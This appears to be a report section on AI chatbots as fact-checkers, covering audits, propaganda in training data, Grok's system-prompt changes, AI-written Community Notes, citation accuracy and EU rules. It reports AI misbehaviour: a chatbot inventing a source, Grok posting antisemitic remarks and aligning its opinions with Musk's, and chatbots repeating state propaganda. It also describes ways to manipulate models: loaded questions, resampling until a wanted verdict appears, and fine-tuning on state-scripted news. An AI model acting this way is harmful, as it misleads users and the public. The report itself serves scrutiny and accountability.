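The comparison with search is rough because a search page passed if it had one sound link, even one that few people would open, and a chatbot could avoid a complete failure with one caveat. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it, then added in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. The debunk rate is stricter and implies that roughly 45 of the 180 chatbot answers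 were muddled or wrong.

Google said its products had done well but objected to the method, arguing that many "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Someone who has just seen one of these stories may well ask such questions, though they are unusual. Microsoft said its AI answers were grounded in search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. Bing no longer shows a summary for the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft, so repeating the test with those queries would make Bing look better than it is. Anthropic and Meta described their safeguards, and the makers of Grok and Yandex did not respond.

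The test was also small and entirely in English, and it included no true claims. NPR judged the gist of each answer instead of checking every sentence, and it relied on NewsGuard for both the claims and the reference verdicts.

The results give some support to the data-void explanation. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Huo also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, who found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

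### Questions that assume a falsehood

Anyone can ask a loaded question that can lead a chatbot to a false verdict, and on X the bot's answer appears in public. This effect is well documented, for example in Suzgun and colleagues' test with altered news questions. Unlike the user pressure described earlier, it doesn't require arguing with the chatbot. It is unknown how often people ask loaded questions deliberately to get a false verdict.

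Such questions also make some propaganda tests hard to interpret. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports on a study by the British think tank Demos, which asked five models in English, French and German about 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, founded this supposed human rights group. The models rejected or debunked the claims in 52% of answers, but in 16.6% they endorsed the group's material, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9%, they discussed the subject without mentioning the sanctions on the source.

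flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* objects that Demos asked leading questions about made-up stories and did not show that Russia had designed the sites to influence AI. Both points are reasonable, but the study still shows that a user with a false premise can get apparent confirmation from a sanctioned source. OpenAI said the model that Demos tested, GPT-4.1 mini, had since been retired and had been available only to developers.

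### Pro-China claims in English and Mandarin

In July 2026, NewsGuard tested whether chatbots repeat more propaganda in Mandarin than in English. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, put ten false pro-China claims to 11 chatbots in both languages. These are the shares of answers to neutral and leading questions that repeated the falsehood:

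| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 chatbots | 24% | 33% |
| Claims about Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| Claims about the West | 15% | 25% |
| DeepSeek | 30% | 50% |
| Meta AI | 10% | 25% |

One false claim was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Mistral's chatbot said in English that it found no credible evidence for this, but in Mandarin it confirmed the claim and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

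The gap between languages was smaller for Taiwan than for the West. A likely reason is that foreign media cover so little of Taiwan's local news that Chinese state media dominate English search results too. Each chatbot gave only 20 such answers per language, so Meta AI's rates amount to two false answers in English and five in Mandarin. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. The models NewsGuard lists include Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which were long out of date by July 2026.

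Language models can fail more often in English than in some other languages. An earlier audit, *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), found failure rates of 55% in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 43% in English and 34% in French, counting refusals as failures.

In an August 2026 comparison by NewsGuard, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*). The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer questions about subjects Beijing considers sensitive. Because the 53% includes these non-answers, it overstates how often the chatbots repeated a falsehood and can't be compared directly with the 33% from July.

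A model's country of origin can also be a misleading guide to how well it resists disinformation. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four downloadable models that were built on the same base model and then trained further for different languages. When questioned in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian was the worst at resisting Russian disinformation, and the one adapted for Russian was the best. Only four models were tested, so this may not be a general pattern.

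### State media in the training data

A government can also influence models without trying to, by publishing large amounts of free text for its own citizens and suppressing criticism. AI developers then collect what is left. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this process in China in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They compared state-scripted and state-curated articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset. About 3.1 million documents in the dataset, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, around 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of them in the dataset.

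Waight and colleagues gave the model Llama 2 13B additional training on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese text also made it more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. The original model had described China as an autocracy, but after much more of this training it answered that China was a democratic country.

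The researchers then looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for other questions. Another test covered 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. GPT and Claude models tended to be more favourable to a country's government in that language if the country's press was less free.

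The commercial models in the study were from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the study's authors, repeated the main tests on newer models and reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. All the newer models still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

This is strong evidence that state media can change how a model describes a government, but it doesn't measure how often the model gets facts wrong, since a favourable answer can be accurate. The comparison between countries also shows only a correlation, and companies don't disclose their training data. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional, but warn that governments now have a reason to seek it. The effect could be larger in languages with little other text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136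 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

It is unknown whether the Pravda network has influenced models in this way. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, up from 37 a year earlier. That is still tiny compared with the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release. The model DFRLab tested, Llama 3.1 405B, finished training before most of the Pravda pages existed. It could reproduce an article about Ukrainian "biolabs" by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, but nothing from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so text in the archive does not necessarily end up in a model.

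### Changes to Grok's instructions

A company can change a chatbot's answers much more directly by editing its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. A single added sentence can affect every user at once. The best-documented cases involve Grok, and all date from 2025.

The clearest example of a manipulated fact-check is an instruction, which users discovered in February, that stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee who, it said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

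In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of company policy, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require a review of every change and monitor the answers around the clock.

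xAI made the next change deliberately, over the 4 July weekend. It told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, PolitiFact reports. The instructions required such claims to be substantiated (Fortune, 2025). A few days later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said outdated instructions had made Grok mirror posts on X, including extremist ones (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*).

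xAI also acknowledged that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said and aligned its answer with that. Willison (2025) quotes the statement and the instruction xAI added in response, which told Grok to rely on its own independent analysis. Publishing the prompts made such changes easier to check, but the disclosure was incomplete. Willison found that one line xAI had blamed for the antisemitic posts did not appear in the published history.

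The *New York Times* tested the effect of the instructions by asking Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts xAI had used over time (The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right and about a third to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and it changed to low fertility rates (Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025)). Most of this concerns opinions, so it is weaker evidence about factual verdicts than the February instruction. But a bot that treats news reports as unreliable may also misjudge factual claims that depend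 on them, and the experiments described earlier suggest that many users would accept its verdicts despite its politics.

### Quoting only the wanted verdict

Someone can also ask several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, and share only the answer that suits them. This can spread a false verdict without anyone influencing a model. X users already ask Grok to settle arguments, but how often people hide the answers they dislike is unknown.

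Because a model's answers vary, someone can repeat a question until they get the verdict they want. GDI asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. The model sometimes presented the Russian claim as fact, sometimes attributed it to Russia's defence ministry, with or without a warning, and sometimes found no evidence for it. Repeating a question can work even with a fairly reliable model. If the model gives a particular wrong verdict one time in ten, and each answer is independent, someone who asks eight times has a 57% chance of getting that verdict at least once.

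A genuine screenshot of a chatbot's answer can therefore mislead people about how the chatbot usually answers. On X, readers can look for Grok's other replies under the same post, as DFRLab did with the airport video. But a private conversation leaves no public record of the answers someone chose not to share.

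## What reduces the errors, and what should users be told?

Fewer errors reach the public if people check a model's work first. On X, a single AI program wrote more than half of the Community Notes displayed in June 2026, but human raters decided which notes appeared. Chatbot users have no such filter and have to rely on the information in the answer. A study of Google's AI summaries found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims. Neither the EU's transparency rules for AI nor the fact-checkers' own codes set a standard for how accurate a chatbot's verdicts must be.

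### Who searches, who drafts and who decides

A fact-checking team can share its work with a model in two main ways. The model can look for claims and evidence and leave the verdict to a person, or it can draft the whole fact-check for a person to approve.

Most organisations seem closer to the first arrangement. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) covers 141 organisations in 71 countries. By early 2026, 53% had built AI tools into their work and only 5% used none, down from 20% a year earlier. They used AI mostly for research (77%) and translation (56%), and less for writing or editing (31%). The share that expected AI to take the lead in their work within three years fell from 13% to 6%.

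The fact-checkers whom Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed used AI to transcribe and summarise material and to find earlier fact-checks, but many didn't want it to publish notes without human oversight. One worried that a model developed in one part of the world would misread claims from another. Bozkurt and colleagues propose a system in which AI sorts the posts that users flag, volunteers write notes on the simpler ones, and professionals investigate claims that are complex or could do serious harm. The sorting may be the weak point, since the models in the study of cancer posts were poor at judging how dangerous a claim was.

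Each way of dividing the work between people and models leaves some errors in place. Someone who judges a claim using evidence that a model gathered can spot bad reasoning, but not a document that the search missed. Someone who approves a finished draft can also be misled by it, as wrong explanations misled people in the experiment by Si and colleagues. Professional editors may be harder to mislead, but reading the evidence before the draft would still be sensible.

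### How AI writes Community Notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes, but that only people rate them. X adopted this later that year. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these AI note writers, the Community Writer, as it worked in June 2026. They run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, so they are describing their own product.

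The Community Writer works in these steps:

1. It collects posts that users have doubted, either by requesting a note or by asking something like "@grok is this true?"
2. A filter predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note, and drops most of the others.
3. Two versions of Grok search the web and X, and draft notes. One is Grok 4.20 and the other has extra training on Community Notes data. Either can decline if the post isn't misleading or good sources are missing.
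4. Other models reject weak drafts. One of them compares screenshots of the post and the cited pages. If a note says that a video is old, the cited page must contain the same video.
5. Contributors rate the surviving notes, which carry an AI label on the rating form. X decides which ones to display by the same rule as for notes by people.
6. The program watches the ratings and deletes notes that are doing badly.

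Few of the notes that the models draft are displayed. Over four weeks, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The filter passed 116,649 of them, the models drafted notes for 76,787, and the program submitted notes on 8,981. X displayed notes on 946 of these.

Anyone can build an AI writer, but it must first pass a test on 50 notes. For example, at least 95% of them must have working links. After that, its daily allowance depends on the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. The allowance rises from 50 notes a day when the difference is 10 percentage points to 500 when it is 20.

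### Are the AI notes any good?

Raters like AI-written notes. The Community Writer wrote 41% of all notes proposed in June and 52% of those displayed. Its notes received only 22% of the ratings, partly because the program deletes failing notes early. Miller and colleagues report that AI writers have helped raise the number of notes displayed each day by 86%. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note from a person at all.

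Two independent comparisons seem to contradict each other:

| Comparison | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| R Street, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the think tank R Street, compared all notes by people with all notes by 24 AI accounts. The AI accounts can only write about posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post, including those that hardly anyone sees. This probably explains some of the AI notes' advantage.

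Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On posts with both kinds, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, which X's formula favours. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average score (0.21 against 0.18).

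They conclude that AI notes get better ratings from people across the political spectrum, which slightly overstates their results. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), their estimates imply an advantage of about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The AI notes also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, a subject on which chatbots did badly in Full Fact's trial.

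None of these studies checked whether the AI notes were true. Miller and colleagues cite research in which 97% of the Community Notes examined on Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it was published in 2024, before X allowed AI writers. The Community Writer's training and filters favor notes that raters will find helpful, but raters can find a note helpful even when it is wrong. Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree protects against partisan errors, but not against mistakes that both sides make.

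The raters catch some errors. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found an AI draft that called Donald Trump a private citizen during his second term, and raters kept it off the site. But another false draft spread even though X never displayed it. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note saying that MSNBC's new video of a Boston protest was from 2017. Contributors could see the note, and screenshots of it circulated. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them, which he later deleted.

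Since February 2026, X has also had people and AI write notes together. Grok drafts these "collaborative notes" and revises them as contributors rate them and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May. The suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. Yet X displayed collaborative notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone. De and colleagues point to a shortage of raters as a reason. Most collaborative notes were also on posts with no other note, so the low rate doesn't show that working together makes notes worse.

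Another risk is that a few programs write many of the notes. According to Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. A systematic blind spot in one of them can affect thousands of notes.

### Verdicts, evidence and citations

A Community Note explains what is misleading and links to a source, without a "true" or "false" label. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment in which notes written for a particular post increased trust in fact-checking more than generic misinformation warnings did.

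The experiment by Si and colleagues suggested that whether evidence helps users more than a verdict depends on how often the verdict is right. A good model is right often enough about familiar claims that it makes sense to give users a verdict with a short explanation. For a breaking story or a doubtful photograph, users would probably do better with the evidence.

But links are useful only if the pages support the answer. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, tested this at Washington University in St. Louis. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 produced an AI summary. They used Grok 4.1 Fast to split the summaries into single claims and compare each claim with all the pages that the summary cited. The results for 98,020 claims were:

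| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Direct support | 84.6% |
| Support in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Nothing about the claim | 7.0% |
| A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% |
| Conflicting statements | 1.4% |

The last three rows make up the 11% that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. Human reviewers agreed with Grok on 98 of 100 sampled labels, so the method seems sound, but the 11% is probably too high. The researchers couldn't read pages on social media, and many of the unsupported claims came from summaries that cited such pages. If those pages supported all of those claims, the figure would fall to 5.3%. Some claims may also have been counted as unsupported because weather forecasts changed between the search and the check.

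About 5% of claims on health and about 6% on politics were unsupported, both lower than average. More than half of the searches were about sport, so the overall figure is a poor guide to questions about politicians' claims.

The credibility of the cited sites was almost unrelated to whether they supported the claims (a correlation of about 0.045). Restricting a chatbot to reputable sites may therefore do little to reduce unsupported claims, which arise when the model adds something the sites don't contain.

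An AI answer can be correct even if the pages it links to don't support it. The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for both accuracy and support in a study for the *New York Times* that covered 4,326 searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that users couldn't verify from the links also rose, from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and verifiable fell from about 54% to 40%.

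The 56% looks much worse than the 11% that Xu and colleagues found, mainly because Oumi scored whole answers. Summaries in the Washington University study contained 13 claims on average, and 58% had at least one unsupported claim.

### What a chatbot could disclose

Professional fact-checkers already promise their readers a lot of information. The International Fact-Checking Network's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* requires members to explain their methods and give their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the work. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network's *Code of Standards* goes further on mistakes, requiring members to add a note to any article they correct and keep a public record of corrections.

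Full Fact's benchmark applies similar expectations to chatbots, and also asks them to acknowledge their limitations. Xu and colleagues want Google to publish performance targets for each subject and explain when its summaries appear. These proposals, with a few additions that follow from the errors described earlier, would give users the following:

| Disclosure | Who supports it | Error it would help expose |
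|---|---|---|
| Model and version | No formal proposal, but Full Fact could not tell which version the apps used | An old or weak model, or an unannounced change |
| Date of the information | Full Fact | An outdated figure or policy |
| Whether the model searched | No formal proposal, but it would help users apply Full Fact's test of timeliness | An answer from memory that looks like research |
| Sources | Full Fact, and both codes for their own members | A claim that the cited page doesn't support |
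| Uncertainty | Full Fact | A guess that sounds like a finding |
| Known weak areas | Full Fact, Xu and colleagues | Predictable failures, such as fake images |
| Record of corrections | EFCSN, for its own members | A false verdict that earlier users still believe |

The first three would be the easiest to provide because the software already has this information and could add it automatically. That is safer than asking the model, which can be wrong about its own version. If Full Fact's trial had been able to show which model each app used, Google and OpenAI would have had fewer grounds to object.

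Uncertainty is much harder to convey, because models' stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether they are right. A specific reason for doubt, such as "I found only one report of this", would be more useful than a percentage because the user can check it.

A record of corrections would also have to work differently for chatbots, because they give each user a separate answer, whereas a newspaper can correct an article for everyone who opens it later. Companies could publish a list of widely shared claims that their chatbots got wrong, and alert users who had asked about them.

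### Do warnings change what people do?

Google puts a standard line under its AI summaries saying that they may include mistakes. The same line appears under right and wrong answers, so it can't help users tell them apart.

Li and Aral tested a more specific kind of warning in the experiment on AI search described earlier. They highlighted parts of an answer to show the AI's confidence level. People became less willing to trust and share the answer whether the confidence was high or low. A useful warning would lower trust in wrong answers more than in right ones, but this one apparently made people warier in general. The experiment measured trust and sharing, so it is weak evidence of whether warnings make people open the sources.

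### What the rules require in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), this and the Act's other transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but a recent amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027. Companies must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The law firm COBALT says generative systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this requirement. Companies that break the transparency rules can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

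Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. The Act makes an exception if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. A fact-checking organisation that edits an AI draft can therefore publish it without a label. A chatbot's reply in a private conversation probably doesn't count as published text, though a public reply by Grok might.

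All these duties concern where the text came from. A chatbot that tells users it is an AI still complies with them if it then gives a false verdict. The Act sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, but a general chatbot answering questions about the news would not normally be one.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines, including X and Google Search, to assess and reduce serious risks to public debate and public health, and to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. These duties could cover Grok's replies on X and Google's AI summaries, but the Act doesn't set an acceptable error rate for either. A standalone chatbot has these duties only if the European Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine.

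A code of conduct on disinformation, linked to the Digital Services Act, includes commitments to work with fact-checkers. But companies can choose which parts to sign, and EFCSN reports that Google Search, YouTube and LinkedIn have withdrawn from the fact-checking chapter.

The two fact-checkers' codes apply only to organisations that sign them. The International Fact-Checking Network's code did not mention AI as of February 2026, and neither did the main articles of the European code as of October 2024. Their general rules still apply to work done with AI. For example, the European code requires someone other than the author to edit every fact-check, so publishing a model's verdict unread would seem to break that rule.

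Half of the organisations in the network's survey had formal guidelines for AI, up from 32% a year earlier. The Croatian organisation Faktograf's *Code of Conduct on the Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Technologies* (2025), for instance, has separate principles for editorial and administrative work. Forty per cent of organisations tell readers when AI played a significant part in a fact-check, fewer than 5% said they don't, and 52% said the question didn't apply to them. The network concludes from the 40% figure that openness with readers lags behind, but this seems too harsh, since most of the rest said the question didn't apply.

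### The case for independent audits

Full Fact argues that AI companies shouldn't assess themselves. It cites Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who told the BBC that there was broad agreement on letting independent auditors into AI companies. Suleyman was talking about safety, but Full Fact wants the same principle to apply to the accuracy of everyday answers. An auditor checking safety could confirm that a model won't help someone build a weapon without testing whether it gives the correct rate for a state benefit. The EBU, whose study of news answers is one of the largest outside tests so far, has also called for continuing independent monitoring.

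Outside researchers can already test chatbots, but they have to do it without the companies' help. Xu and colleagues needed a lot of engineering to collect 40 days of Google's summaries, and they ask for a standard way for auditors to get the data. The computer scientist David Bader argues in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) that companies operating at Google's scale should pay for independent audits.

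Google's objections to outside tests are partly fair. According to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, Google rejected Oumi's study because its questions came from an OpenAI test that itself contains errors. If some of the reference answers are wrong, Google loses points for correct answers. But as Bader points out, Google has not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy figures of its own. Giving auditors access would address such objections better than another outside test, and would also settle the argument over whether Full Fact should have tested the apps.

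Audits can also stop being informative once companies know the questions. Full Fact published its 22 questions and benchmark answers, which lets anyone check the scoring but also lets a company fix those 22 answers without improving the rest. An auditor could avoid this by publishing old questions and keeping the current ones secret.

### What the safeguards cost

Getting people to approve a verdict takes time. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), Community Notes have historically appeared after a post has received about 80% of its engagement. AI writers can draft notes faster, but X still needs enough people to rate them. Grok usually answers within minutes because nobody checks its reply first.

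Safeguards can also leave people with fewer answers. Google's summaries appeared for 7.5% of the political searches that Xu and colleagues ran, compared with 13.7% of all searches. Users lose fairly little when a summary is missing, since they still get the ordinary links. A chatbot that declines to answer may leave the user with nothing, so it should at least suggest where to look.

The most serious problem is that many of these safeguards depend on professional fact-checkers. Models make far fewer errors when they can use published fact-checks. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 45% of organisations lost revenue in 2025, and 76% called themselves financially vulnerable or in crisis. On average, 34% of their revenue came from Meta, which has ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) counted about 4% fewer fact-checking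 projects than a year earlier.

AI companies pay for little of this work. About 63% of the organisations let AI companies' software copy their websites, but only 3% had a formal agreement with an AI company. Xu and colleagues suggest licensing or revenue-sharing deals between Google and the publishers it relies on. Such deals would give fact-checkers a conflict of interest, because they would take money from companies whose chatbots they also test. The network's code already requires members to disclose commercial relationships that could influence a fact-check.
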